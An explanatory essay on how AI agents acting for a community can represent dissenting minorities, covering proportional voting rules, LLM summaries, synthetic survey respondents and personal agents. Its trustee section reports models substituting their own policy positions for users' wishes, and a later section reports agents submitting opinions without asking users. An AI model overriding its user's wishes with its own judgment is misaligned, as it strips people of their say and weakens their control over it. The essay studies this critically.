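A parliament either passes a law or doesn't, and an agent likewise can't give dissenters a 30% share of a single yes-or-no decision. It can represent them proportionally only across several things, such as a group of delegates, a set of statements or a series of decisions.

Start with delegates. The community elects ten, and members can approve as many candidates as they like. That makes one delegate for every ten members. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014), by Haris Aziz and colleagues, proposes a minimum standard called justified representation: if at least ten members all approve the same candidate, at least one of those members must approve one of the winners. (In general, n members electing k delegates need a group of n/k.)

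For 30 dissenters this isn't much. Even if all 30 approve the same three candidates, the community can elect one of the three alongside nine mainstream delegates and meet the standard. Two stronger standards take account of the group's size:

- Under *proportional justified representation*, which a 2016 paper of the same name examines, 30 members who agree on three candidates must have at least three winners that somebody among them approves.
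- Under *extended justified representation*, at least one of the 30 must personally approve three winners.

Suppose ten of the dissenters also approve of Xavier, another ten of Yusuf and the last ten of Zoe. If the community elects these three and seven mainstream delegates, the result meets the proportional standard but not the extended one, because each dissenter approves of only one winner.

*Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out a gap even in the extended standard, which counts a group as represented once one member is. The standard also applies to every smaller group within the 30, which narrows the gap. Any 20 of them must include someone who approves at least two winners, and any ten must include someone who approves at least one. But one dissenter could still approve three winners while ten approve two, ten approve one and nine approve none.

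Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, apply the same idea to opinions. A language model reads what people wrote about an issue and produces a few statements, each of which stands for an equal share of them. For 100 people and five statements, the process works like this:

1. Find a statement and 20 people such that even the least satisfied of the 20 likes it as much as possible.
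2. Add the statement to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain.

Given the final list, no one could write another statement that 20 people would all rate at or above some level while all rating their own statement below that level.

The proof assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly, always finds the best statement, and can consider enough people at once. If it can consider only 16 of the 100 at a time, no process can guarantee the result. Larger batches may still need an impractical number of attempts in the worst case. Fish and colleagues think real opinions are orderly enough for random samples to work, in which case the sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

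They tried the process on abortion policy, using the opinions of 100 US residents to write five statements. They then asked 100 other residents to rate the statements and matched 20 people to each. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Asking the same model directly for five representative statements did almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three who felt less than "well" represented.

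The list still left some people unrepresented. Five participants gave the top rating to an unlisted statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases, and they rated their own statement lower. They were too few to add it to the list, which required 20 people per statement.

A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), considers how much space each opinion should get. A list with one statement for a policy and one against it is misleading if 90% of people are on one side. The paper's standard gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Our dissenters would get 30% of the community's published position, so other communities could see that they exist. They would still have no influence if the agent cast every vote with the majority.

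### A 30% chance

An agent that has thousands of conversations could also vary its answers between them. The usual method for training language models on people's preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, doesn't produce this variation by itself. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and the training optimises fully for everyone's ratings, the model gives that answer every time.

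In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose population-proportional alignment, in which an agent's chance of giving each answer reflects how many people like that answer best. Their method uses comparisons between pairs of answers to score each answer by the share of people who prefer it to its toughest rival, then makes the chances proportional to the scores.

With only the temple and the observatory to choose from, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent supports the observatory exactly 30% of the time. Adding a third option can lower that share. Suppose the school is everyone's second choice. It loses to the temple by 70 to 30 and beats the observatory by 70 to 30, so its score is 0.3. The scores now add up to 1.3, and the chances become 54% for the temple and 23% each for the observatory and the school. The dissenters lose almost a quarter of their share, even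 though nobody ranks the school first.

The method can't avoid this, because the same comparisons could come from a community where 30% put the school first and nobody put the observatory first. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group its full share. With M options, such a method can guarantee each group at most 2/M of that share. An agent that asked members directly for their first choice wouldn't have this problem.

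A group with 30% of the population can never raise its favourite's chance above 65% by misreporting its preferences, and the limit is often lower. But a method that gives options proportional chances cannot always choose an option that beats every other in a majority vote. Kim and colleagues measured this conflict using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard training, people preferred the recommended film to a random one 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being recommended. Under the proportional method, the figure was 60%, but every film got at least 49% of its fair chance.

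An agent can get the overall shares of opinion right and still be wrong about who holds which view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equal groups, one of which supports a proposal by 80% to 20% while the other opposes it by the same margin. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still report the correct 50–50 split overall. A bloc agent with the same fault could concede the project the dissenters value most while reporting their number correctly.

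Giving dissenters a chance of winning is also a poor substitute for giving them a share of the outcome when there is only one decision. In a single vote on embryo editing, they would have a 30% chance of getting everything they want and would otherwise get nothing.

### Taking turns

Most communities make many decisions, so an agent could let the dissenters decide some of them. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) adapts the standards for delegates to a series of votes. If 30% of members agree with each other on all ten decisions in a series, at least three of the results should please someone in the group. If they agree on only five of the ten, the minimum is 30% of five, rounded down to one.

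One of their rules, based on an idea that the mathematician Edvard Phragmén published in 1894, needs no knowledge of future decisions. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the people who got their way share. The rule then favours people with less load. In our community, each member of the mainstream carries a load of 1/70 after winning the first decision and 2/70 after winning the second. A third win would raise that to 3/70, more than the 1/30 that each dissenter would carry after a first win, so the dissenters win the third decision. They also win the sixth, and either the ninth or the tenth.

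Another rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives everyone an equal budget and charges the winners for each decision. The agent must know in advance how many decisions there will be. The rule picks the option that costs each supporter least, and an option with 70 supporters costs each of them less than one with 30. If a community splits 70 to 30 over ten decisions, the mainstream therefore wins the first seven and runs out of money, and the dissenters win the last three. This gives the dissenters their share if they still agree with each other by then. If they agreed only on the early questions, they could get less than their share, and Chandak and colleagues show that the rule can fail the proportional standard for this reason.

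| Rule | What the agent must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Phragmén's rule | Only past and current votes | Proportional standard |
| Method of Equal Shares | Also the number of decisions | Extended standard, for groups that always agree |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Everyone's views on every decision | Extended standard |

The last rule in the table gives a member 1 point for their first win, 1/2 for their second, 1/3 for their third and so on, then picks the set of results with the highest total. An agent could use it to plan a whole treaty at once, but not to handle questions as they come up.

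All three guarantees assume that members say which options they accept. If members only rank the options, their rankings don't show which ones are acceptable. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) requires a series of results to be fair wherever the cutoff for acceptability lies. It finds that no rule can then always meet the extended standard, even with full knowledge of the future.

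Taking turns may reduce the average member's satisfaction very little. Chandak and colleagues applied their rules to real ballots from California and Colorado, on which people had voted for many offices and proposals at once. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option each time, while average satisfaction hardly changed. In simulations with separate camps of voters, choosing the most popular option often gave the least satisfied quarter of voters almost nothing.

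Small groups remain a problem. The church's 40 carriers of a fatal disease are 4% of its 1,000 members, so they would need to agree on at least 25 decisions before the rules guaranteed that one would go their way. Chandak and colleagues prove that lowering the required group size even slightly, for every group, can make it impossible to meet every group's guarantee. The rules also give a vote on the church's parking policy the same weight as the vote on embryo editing, which affects whether the carriers' children live. The carriers therefore couldn't count on winning the embryo editing vote, the only one they care much about.

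### Saving votes for what matters

Storable votes let people choose which decisions to fight for. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give everyone the same number of votes and let them use several on one question. They illustrate the need for this with 55 people who support three proposals and 45 who oppose them:

| Proposal | Value to each of the 55 if it passes | Value to each of the 45 if it fails |
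|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under majority rule, all three pass. But the third is worth only 55 in total to its supporters, and stopping it is worth 135 to its opponents. If everyone instead has six votes and spreads them in proportion to how much they care, the majority casts 55 votes on the third proposal and the minority casts 135, so it fails. The other two still pass.

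Exaggeration is harder here than under the sum rule, because a vote used on one question can't be used on another. The minority can't win everything by claiming to care a lot about everything. But the majority has more votes in total, and can win any question if it guesses where the minority will concentrate its votes.

Casella and colleagues tested the system with students in groups of three against two. Each pair of groups voted on two proposals, and every student had one ordinary vote for each proposal plus two bonus votes. The minority would never have won under majority rule. The results depended on whether the members of a group cared equally about each proposal or had separate priorities:

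| Priorities within each group | Minority's share of wins | Minority's earnings per person, compared with the majority's | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 22–26% | 32–44% | +2 points |
| Different | About 15% | 16–20% | −10 points |

(Efficiency measures how much of the possible gain over random decisions the voters achieved. One session, with groups of five and four whose members had different priorities, gave the minority about 23% of wins, and the efficiency figure for different priorities includes it.)

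Minorities won reasonably often, and helping them caused little or no overall loss when their members shared the same priorities, but a noticeable loss when they didn't. In some sessions a single student cast all of a group's votes, which should have made coordination easy. These sessions did somewhat worse than the theory predicted, largely because several students in one of them voted almost at random. A competent agent for the dissenters might avoid that mistake.

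A second study, *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008), used people's own reports of how strongly they felt about real ballot questions. It estimated that with one bonus vote, a minority with particularly intense preferences would win at least one contest 15–30% of the time. When the minority won, the total benefit to voters rose in 85–95% of cases.

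Our 30 dissenters would do worse than the students. With two proposals and two bonus votes each, they can put at most 90 votes on one proposal, while the 70 mainstream members can put 140 on both. A minority with shared priorities needs to be about 40% of the community to have any chance in this version. More decisions would help the dissenters, because with four proposals and four bonus votes each, they could put 150 votes on one proposal and beat a majority that spread its votes evenly.

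### What fairness inside costs outside

An agent that splits its community's 100 votes 70–30 gives the mainstream a net advantage of only 40 votes. Kikuchi and Koriyama proved that a community that splits its votes this way loses influence to communities that vote as a bloc.

Taking turns changes the form of this loss. Suppose the agent casts all 100 votes together on each of ten decisions, for the mainstream's view on seven and for the dissenters' on three. The mainstream's average net advantage is still 40 votes. But if everyone outside the community splits by a margin of 60 votes each time, a net 40 votes never changes the result, while 100 votes cast together always decide it. The dissenters would get their way on three decisions and the mainstream on seven.

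The mainstream would still prefer to win all ten decisions, so it would have a reason to cancel the arrangement whenever the dissenters' turn came. The dissenters' three decisions are safe only if the mainstream can't rewrite the agent's instructions between votes.

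## Do AI systems lose minority views when they speak for a group?

A fair internal rule helps dissenters only if the agent knows what they think. Suppose the church's agent divides its 1,000 votes proportionally but has recorded 950 members as opponents of embryo editing when only 700 are. It then casts 50 votes for editing instead of 300, and the votes of the other 250 dissenters go to the opposing side.

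An agent can read what members write, or it can guess their views from facts such as their age, religion and politics. Language models have made mistakes at both, but they have done much worse at guessing.

### One statement for a small group

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models that writes a statement on behalf of people who disagree. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how discussion leads to mutual understanding. If a group is discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, the process works like this:

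1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts to show the group, whose members then rank them for real.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to draft and rank new versions.
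6. The members rank the new versions and choose between the best of them and the original winner.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues review the 2024 experiments. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than human mediators' statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statement weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statement gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

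The voting rule can't explain why the minority got its share. The machine used the Schulze method, which picks the draft that would beat each of the others head-to-head, if there is one. In a group split 70 to 30, a draft that ignored the 30 would win if all 70 ranked it first. So either the machine rarely wrote such drafts, or enough people in the majority preferred statements that included other views. Neither is certain in a church whose majority considers the dissenting view sinful.

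Dissenters probably gain extra weight after the critiques because they have more to criticise in a statement they dislike, and so may supply more of the material for the second round.

Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could give minorities more weight by changing the voting rule. An earlier system, from 2022, tried a range of rules, from one that weighs everyone equally to one that counts only the least satisfied person. Suppose 70 people rate a draft at 9 out of 10 and the other 30 rate it at 2, while all 100 rate a blander draft at 6. The first draft wins by 690 to 600 if the ratings are added up, but the blander one wins by 6 to 2 if only the least satisfied person counts. However, members can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings, and under the second rule a single member who hates everything could dictate the result.

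The experiments used small groups, and according to the review, researchers have so far done little empirical work on whether such systems succeed. The machine is also designed to find common ground, which dissenters don't always want. The church's 300 might prefer a statement that reports the disagreement to one everybody can sign.

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

A large community could give everyone's opinions to a language model and ask for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models this way. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote their opinions, and the models summarised 10 to 300 of these at a time.

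To score the summaries, the researchers asked 4,500 other people to write their opinions and then rate a summary from 1 to 5. One rating was for representativeness, or how well the summary captured the rater's opinion. They then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. The model compared each summary with each opinion and gave a score between 0 and 1.

They studied minorities on two of the questions, tariff policy and how AI changes people's lives, with 1,000 new participants for each. They defined a minority in two ways. Under the first, people belonged to the minority if they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second used software that measures how similar texts are. On tariffs, this method sorted people by whether they were positive, negative or neutral, then picked the 10% of opinions in each group that stood out most from similar ones. On AI, it did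 the same within groups of opinions on the same topic.

| How the researchers chose the minority | Gap in representativeness, tariffs | Gap in representativeness, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual text | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| At random, as a check | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

Every model represented the self-reported minority less well than everyone else, and most models also represented people with unusual opinions less well. Given how the researchers scaled the ratings, a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. These gaps are modest, but the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

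Fewer than 10% of the people who were in the minority under either definition were in the minority under both. One person wanted more data before judging tariffs and felt alone in this, although many others had written something similar. Another thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and did not realize that this view was unusual.

Neither definition fits the church's dissenters very well. They might know that most of their country agrees with them about embryo editing, and would then say that their opinion is common. Their reasons might also be ordinary among people who support editing, so software that compares them only with other supporters would overlook them. The results are good evidence that summaries lose hesitant and eccentric opinions, but summaries are probably less likely to lose the view of a 30% camp with a clear and familiar argument.

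The scoring model is another reason for caution. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which is much better than the next best model's 0.20 but leaves plenty of room for error. If the model has trouble recognising unusual opinions in a summary, its scores will show a gap that a human reader wouldn't find. Comparing random groups doesn't rule this out.

The Habermas Machine compares every draft with every member's opinion and then lets the members object. A model that writes a summary in a single pass does neither, which may be why minorities fared worse with it. But the single-pass summaries also covered much larger groups and were judged by different measures, so nobody yet knows how much the extra steps help.

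### Guessing opinions from identity

Members may not have time to write an opinion on every question their community negotiates over, so their agent could guess their opinions instead. Survey researchers have tried this with synthetic respondents. They give a language model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman with a degree, and ask it to answer as that person might.

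In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to ten questions from a US survey and 16 questions about values from a survey of 63 countries. The researchers gave the models only people's demographic characteristics, which in the US survey included their politics. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained.

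Suppose half of a community is liberal and half is conservative, and 60% of the liberals but only 40% of the conservatives agree with some statement. Politics then explains 4% of the variation in their answers, because most of the disagreement is within each group. If 95% of the liberals and 5% of the conservatives agreed, politics would explain 81%.

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% among real Americans and about 67% in one model's answers. An agent that relied on the models' answers would underestimate how much liberals disagree with each other, and how much conservatives do.

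These were the most extreme cases. In the US survey, the median exaggeration was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Some of that could be noise, since the models simulated only about 100 people per question. If those people fall into seven political categories, chance alone would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation, but nowhere near 60%.

The models were also poor at predicting individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues built a simple table of the most common answers among real people with the same characteristics. It was right 59% of the time on the US questions, and no model beat it. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. A model that matched the table would still get dissenters wrong, because the table predicts the same answer for everyone with the same characteristics.

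More information about each person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built "digital twins" of people on its survey panel from their profiles and earlier answers. Smith reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially many errors about Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), part of the same research, Smith reports that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

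### Differences that shrink

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite error. They used two US surveys, on economic inequality and national identity, with about 2,500 people in total. For each person, a model received 15 facts, such as age, income and religion, and the person's answers to eight questions. It then estimated the probability of each possible answer to a new question. They tested 14 models and compared pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points.

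Among the 11 models that anyone can download, the median model shrank the differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within five points of each other.

In the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. On attitudes, the typical difference between religious groups disappeared, and some differences reversed. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers atheists were more likely to say it. An agent for a value community needs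 to get attitudes right above all, especially religious ones.

The models received enough information to make better predictions. An ordinary statistical model that learned from other people's answers to the same questions recovered 74% of the size of the differences in the inequality survey and 55% in the national identity survey. Because that model needed some real answers to each question, a community that wants its agent to guess well would first have to ask at least some of its members.

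### How both errors can occur

The same model predictions can understate or exaggerate a difference between groups, depending on how researchers turn them into answers. Suppose 70% of conservatives and 30% of liberals oppose a policy, a difference of 40 points. A model gives each conservative a 54% chance of opposing it and each liberal a 46% chance. Averaging these chances within each group gives a difference of only 8 points. But if researchers use each person's most likely answer, every conservative opposes the policy and no liberal does, a difference of 100 points.

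Wang and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities. They suggest that asking for a single answer per person, as Pew did, may enlarge the small differences they found. Tests by Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. When they ran the same single-answer prompt twice, two of their models changed only 1–3% of their answers, far fewer than they would have if they had drawn those answers from a spread of opinion.

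This probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when they asked for probabilities. It also matters which differences each study counted. Wang and colleagues counted only differences that exist among real people, so their main measure could not detect divisions that existed only in a model's answers. Chen and colleagues found many of these. For example, people with different levels of education differ by less than five points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but one model put them 74 points apart. A model can thus miss real divisions in a population and add false ones. The choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both studies included Llama 3.1 8B.

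A model can shrink minority views even when it has some of the right information, because it may barely use that information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found that internal parts of Mistral-7B, a small language model, arranged demographic groups in a pattern that partly matched how differently those groups answer surveys. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. The Pew Research Center, describing the wider research, says that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

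### What wrong guesses do to a dissenter

Suppose the church and the humanist association both use proportional agents that guess their members' views on embryo editing. A stereotyping agent gives every member the community's usual answer. A flattening agent gets the total right but shrinks the difference in support between the communities to a fifth of its real size, from 70 percentage points (30% against 100%) to 14:

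| Views the agents use | Church votes for editing | Association votes for editing | Total for | Total against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real views | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Stereotyped | 0 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flattened | 565 | 635 | 1,200 | 700 |

Stereotyping turns a proportional rule into a winner-take-all rule. The church's agent divides its votes among the views it has on record, but it has only one, so that view gets every vote and the ban passes. The error is in the record, so checking the rule would not reveal it.

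Flattening appears to help the church's dissenters by crediting them with 265 supporters they don't have. It harms the church's majority, whose own agent now reports that most members support editing. The example also favors the agent by assuming that the total is right. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the models' estimates for whole populations were 22 to 51 points away from the real distribution of answers.

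Dissenters are worse off if they belong to an identifiable group inside their community. Suppose most of the church's support for editing comes from younger members. A flattening agent would attribute nearly the same views to old and young, so other communities would not learn that the young would bargain for something different. The agent would also have no information about the 40 carriers of a fatal disease unless their profiles mentioned it.

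When an agent guesses members' views from their profiles, no member has any influence, even those who get what they want. If the 300 dissenters all changed their minds tomorrow, the agent's guess would stay the same because their ages, incomes and religion would not have changed.

Giving the agent some of a person's own answers may not fix this. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept each person's eight answers but attached a stranger's profile. If the models had relied on the answers, the real differences between groups should have remained after the swap, but only 12% of them did in the inequality survey. When the researchers grouped the same predictions by the strangers' profiles, 36% of the differences reappeared.

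Income shows this most clearly. People with high incomes were 45 points more likely than people with modest incomes to own shares or similar investments outside their retirement accounts. The median model's predictions differed by 51 points between the incomes in the attached profiles, and by only 2 points between people's actual incomes. An agent that follows labels will therefore tend to get dissenters wrong. (Agents built from far more of one person's own data still have trouble with what Toubia (2025) calls the unique judgments of specific people.)

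### Passing on one person's dissent

A group may know what a dissenter thinks and still not listen. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 96 people in South Korea in 24 groups of four. Each group discussed in an online chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Three members played seniors, whose instructions favoured the safe choice, and the fourth played a junior, whose instructions favoured a bold one. The juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

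Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI read the chat and posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that a person was behind some of the AI's objections. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

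| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safest, but it did the reverse. Interviews suggest why. The seniors found the AI easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose argument they ignored had watched the group reject it without knowing whose it was. Others disliked the AI's wording, or struggled to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI and waiting for it to post.

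When the AI argued only on its own behalf, the junior was no worse off if the seniors ignored its objections. The objections also made disagreement seem more normal, and one junior was relieved not to be the only person who stood out.

Only 12 juniors used each version, and they were defending opinions the researchers had assigned them. People with real convictions might react more strongly to hearing an AI reword their views, or care less about the wording as long as someone makes their case. The ratings are also weak evidence of the juniors' power. Overall, the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so the counterarguments may have made juniors happier with a process they still usually lost. A bloc agent that argues with its own majority could have the same effect on a persistent minority.

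The private channel had to hide the fact that anyone disagreed, because in a group with only one junior, saying "a member disagrees" would effectively identify that person. The church's agent could safely publish the number of dissenters, and a majority would find it harder to ignore 300 of its own members than to ignore a machine.

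## Do personal AI agents represent dissenters better?

Personal agents legalised embryo editing by 1,200 votes to 700 because each agent voted exactly as its user would have. Real agents may not match their users so closely, because even an agent that works for one person can misunderstand them, guess when it lacks information, or concede too easily in an argument. Dissenters have the most to lose if such mistakes push everyone's agents towards the majority's view.

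*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as an agent that leads the group to an outcome people value as much as the one it would have reached if the user had taken part in person. The agent doesn't have to use the user's own words.

An agent can meet this standard without serving a dissenter. If a vote goes 700 to 300, no single ballot changes the result, so an agent that voted against its user's wishes would still pass. Jarrett and colleagues define the standard over a range of decision procedures, which in theory solves much of this problem, but their experiment used only one, a version of the Habermas Machine in which language models critiqued draft statements in place of the people they represented. When an untrained model replaced one person, the final statement changed fairly little,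 and the researchers noticed that the machine disregards outlying critiques. Those critiques may have been odd rather than dissenting, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that critiques help minorities. But a group's statement can evidently stay much the same when one member's agent misrepresents that member.

Reservations seem especially easy to lose. One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller of the researchers' two trained models turned this into plain agreement, while the larger one kept the reservation.

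### From an interview to a vote

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, analyse their public platform of that name, where agents deliberate while their users are away. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, describe a system from Google DeepMind in which each agent speaks for one person in a group discussion. Suppose one of the church's carriers of a fatal disease wants the law to allow embryo editing, but only for fatal diseases. In systems like these, her agent would work roughly as follows:

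1. The agent interviews her or studies her past choices. In the DeepMind system, the interview has one opening question and two follow-ups, so her limit to fatal diseases may never come up.
2. The agent stores what it has learned. On Habermolt it writes a profile in ordinary prose and decides what is worth recording, so the limit may drop out here.
3. When embryo editing comes up for discussion, the agent writes an opinion from the profile, often without asking her first. Any gap in the profile leaves room for the model's own assumptions.
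4. The agent argues, ranks proposals or votes. It may concede a point that she would have defended.
5. She can correct the agent afterwards, if she looks.

Her agent could fail to express her view even if the profile is accurate. Habermolt's instructions require an agent to open with a clear claim and forbid words such as "however", because its designers wanted to avoid bland summaries of both sides. An agent following these instructions would have trouble writing "yes, but only for fatal diseases". When users corrected their agents, they often softened absolute claims or added a consideration the agent had left out.

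Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised an opinion. Correcting the profile affects only future opinions, so the carrier would have to find and fix the earlier ones herself. People whose views match the model's assumptions lose little by never checking what their agents submit.

### What members tell their agents

Explaining your views takes effort and costs some privacy, so people may not tell their agents everything. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to reveal. Nobody lies in the model. Each agent starts from a default, which is its guess about people in general, and fills the gaps with that. In the simplest version, if a user reveals a share *s* of their view, the agent on average argues for

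*s* × (the user's view) + (1 − *s*) × (the default)

The decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants it close to their own view, but each further disclosure is more burdensome than the last, so nobody reveals everything.

Suppose views lie on a number line and the default is 0. With the costs that the researchers use in their simulations, the model gives these results:

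| The two people's views | Share each reveals | Decision if both take part in person | Decision with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 81% and 0% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 and 3 | 67% each | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and −3 | 89% each | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the person at 3 explains a great deal and still ends up 1.8 away from the decision, compared with 1 away if they had decided in person, while the person at 1 explains nothing and ends up only 0.2 away. In the second row, two people who agree completely get a decision that neither wants, because each relies on the other to do the explaining. Opponents reveal more because each has to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and in the third row the result matches what they would have reached in person.

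In the model, people close to the default therefore do better, and they aren't necessarily the majority of their community. If a language model's default is that most people accept embryo editing, the church's majority has to explain more than its dissenters do. The second row is more worrying for dissenters who share an unusual view, since each could leave the others to explain it. The model covers only two people. With 1,000 members, one person's effect on the average would be tiny, so the incentive to explain oneself would probably be even weaker.

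Agents can still be worth using if taking part in person is so burdensome that the time they save outweighs the worse decision for the pair as a whole. This matters for dissenters who would otherwise stay silent.

### Agents that sound alike

Habermolt offers some evidence about how strong a model's default can be. Low and colleagues used software to score how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another, on a scale where 1 is the most alike:

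| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its stored profile, unaided | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an outside agent that the user ran | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of the agents that wrote them had substantial profiles. Opinions from outside agents were no more diverse, even though those agents probably ran on a wider range of models. Agents with longer profiles wrote opinions slightly closer to everyone else's.

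Interviews on the topic recovered some of the diversity, but 33 opinions is a small sample, and people who choose to be interviewed may already have more distinctive views. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the agents got anyone's position wrong, since two agents could open with the same stock phrase and then vote on opposite sides.

If agents do fall back on a shared default, their errors won't cancel out. Suppose one in ten of the church's agents votes by the default instead of its user's view. The church then casts 370 votes for embryo editing instead of 300 if the default supports editing, and 270 if the default opposes it. The dissenters gain in the first case only because the default matches their view.

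A dissenter can protect themselves by giving a fresh interview on the questions they care about most. The 40 carriers might well do this for embryo editing. They are unlikely to do it for hundreds of smaller questions, and the main attraction of a personal agent is that it can handle those on its own.

### Wishes or interests?

An agent could understand its user perfectly and still vote differently from how the user would, if its job is to serve the user's interests rather than their wishes. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a delegate, and one who uses their own judgment a trustee. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling his voters that a representative who gave up his own judgment in favor of their opinion would betray them.

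Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches, using four language models and 100 fictional Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be in the short and long run if they voted yes or no, then chose the option with the higher total. The researchers also asked each model for its own position with no voter in mind. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched that position when the trustees gave heavy weight to the long run:

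| Fictional voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 percentage points to 24. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees.

Trustees help whichever side shares the model's position, whether that side is the majority or the minority. A community of people like these Republicans would usually oppose the model's position by 81 to 19 with delegates but support it by 62 to 38 with trustees, so its dissenters would win with trustees. Trustees would work against a conservative dissenter in a liberal community, whose own agent might even vote with the majority.

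The case for trustees is stronger on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. There, Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. A trustee might help people who disagree with their community because they have the facts wrong. But dissent in a value community often has little to do with facts. Suppose a carrier opposes embryo editing because she believes it is a sin. A trustee that weighed her family's health over 30 years could easily vote for it, and she would lose her say on a matter of conscience.

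Because the voters were fictional, the researchers couldn't check whether a trustee had served them well or a delegate had predicted their votes correctly. The models are also several generations old. The results are therefore evidence that the choice between delegates and trustees matters, but weaker evidence of how far a current agent would move a real person's vote. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users if an agent acts as a trustee.

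### Statements that everyone can sign

Agents on Habermolt combine their opinions by voting. Any agent can propose a statement for the whole group, all the agents rank the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Low and colleagues wanted statements that people would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on, but found that these aims conflict.

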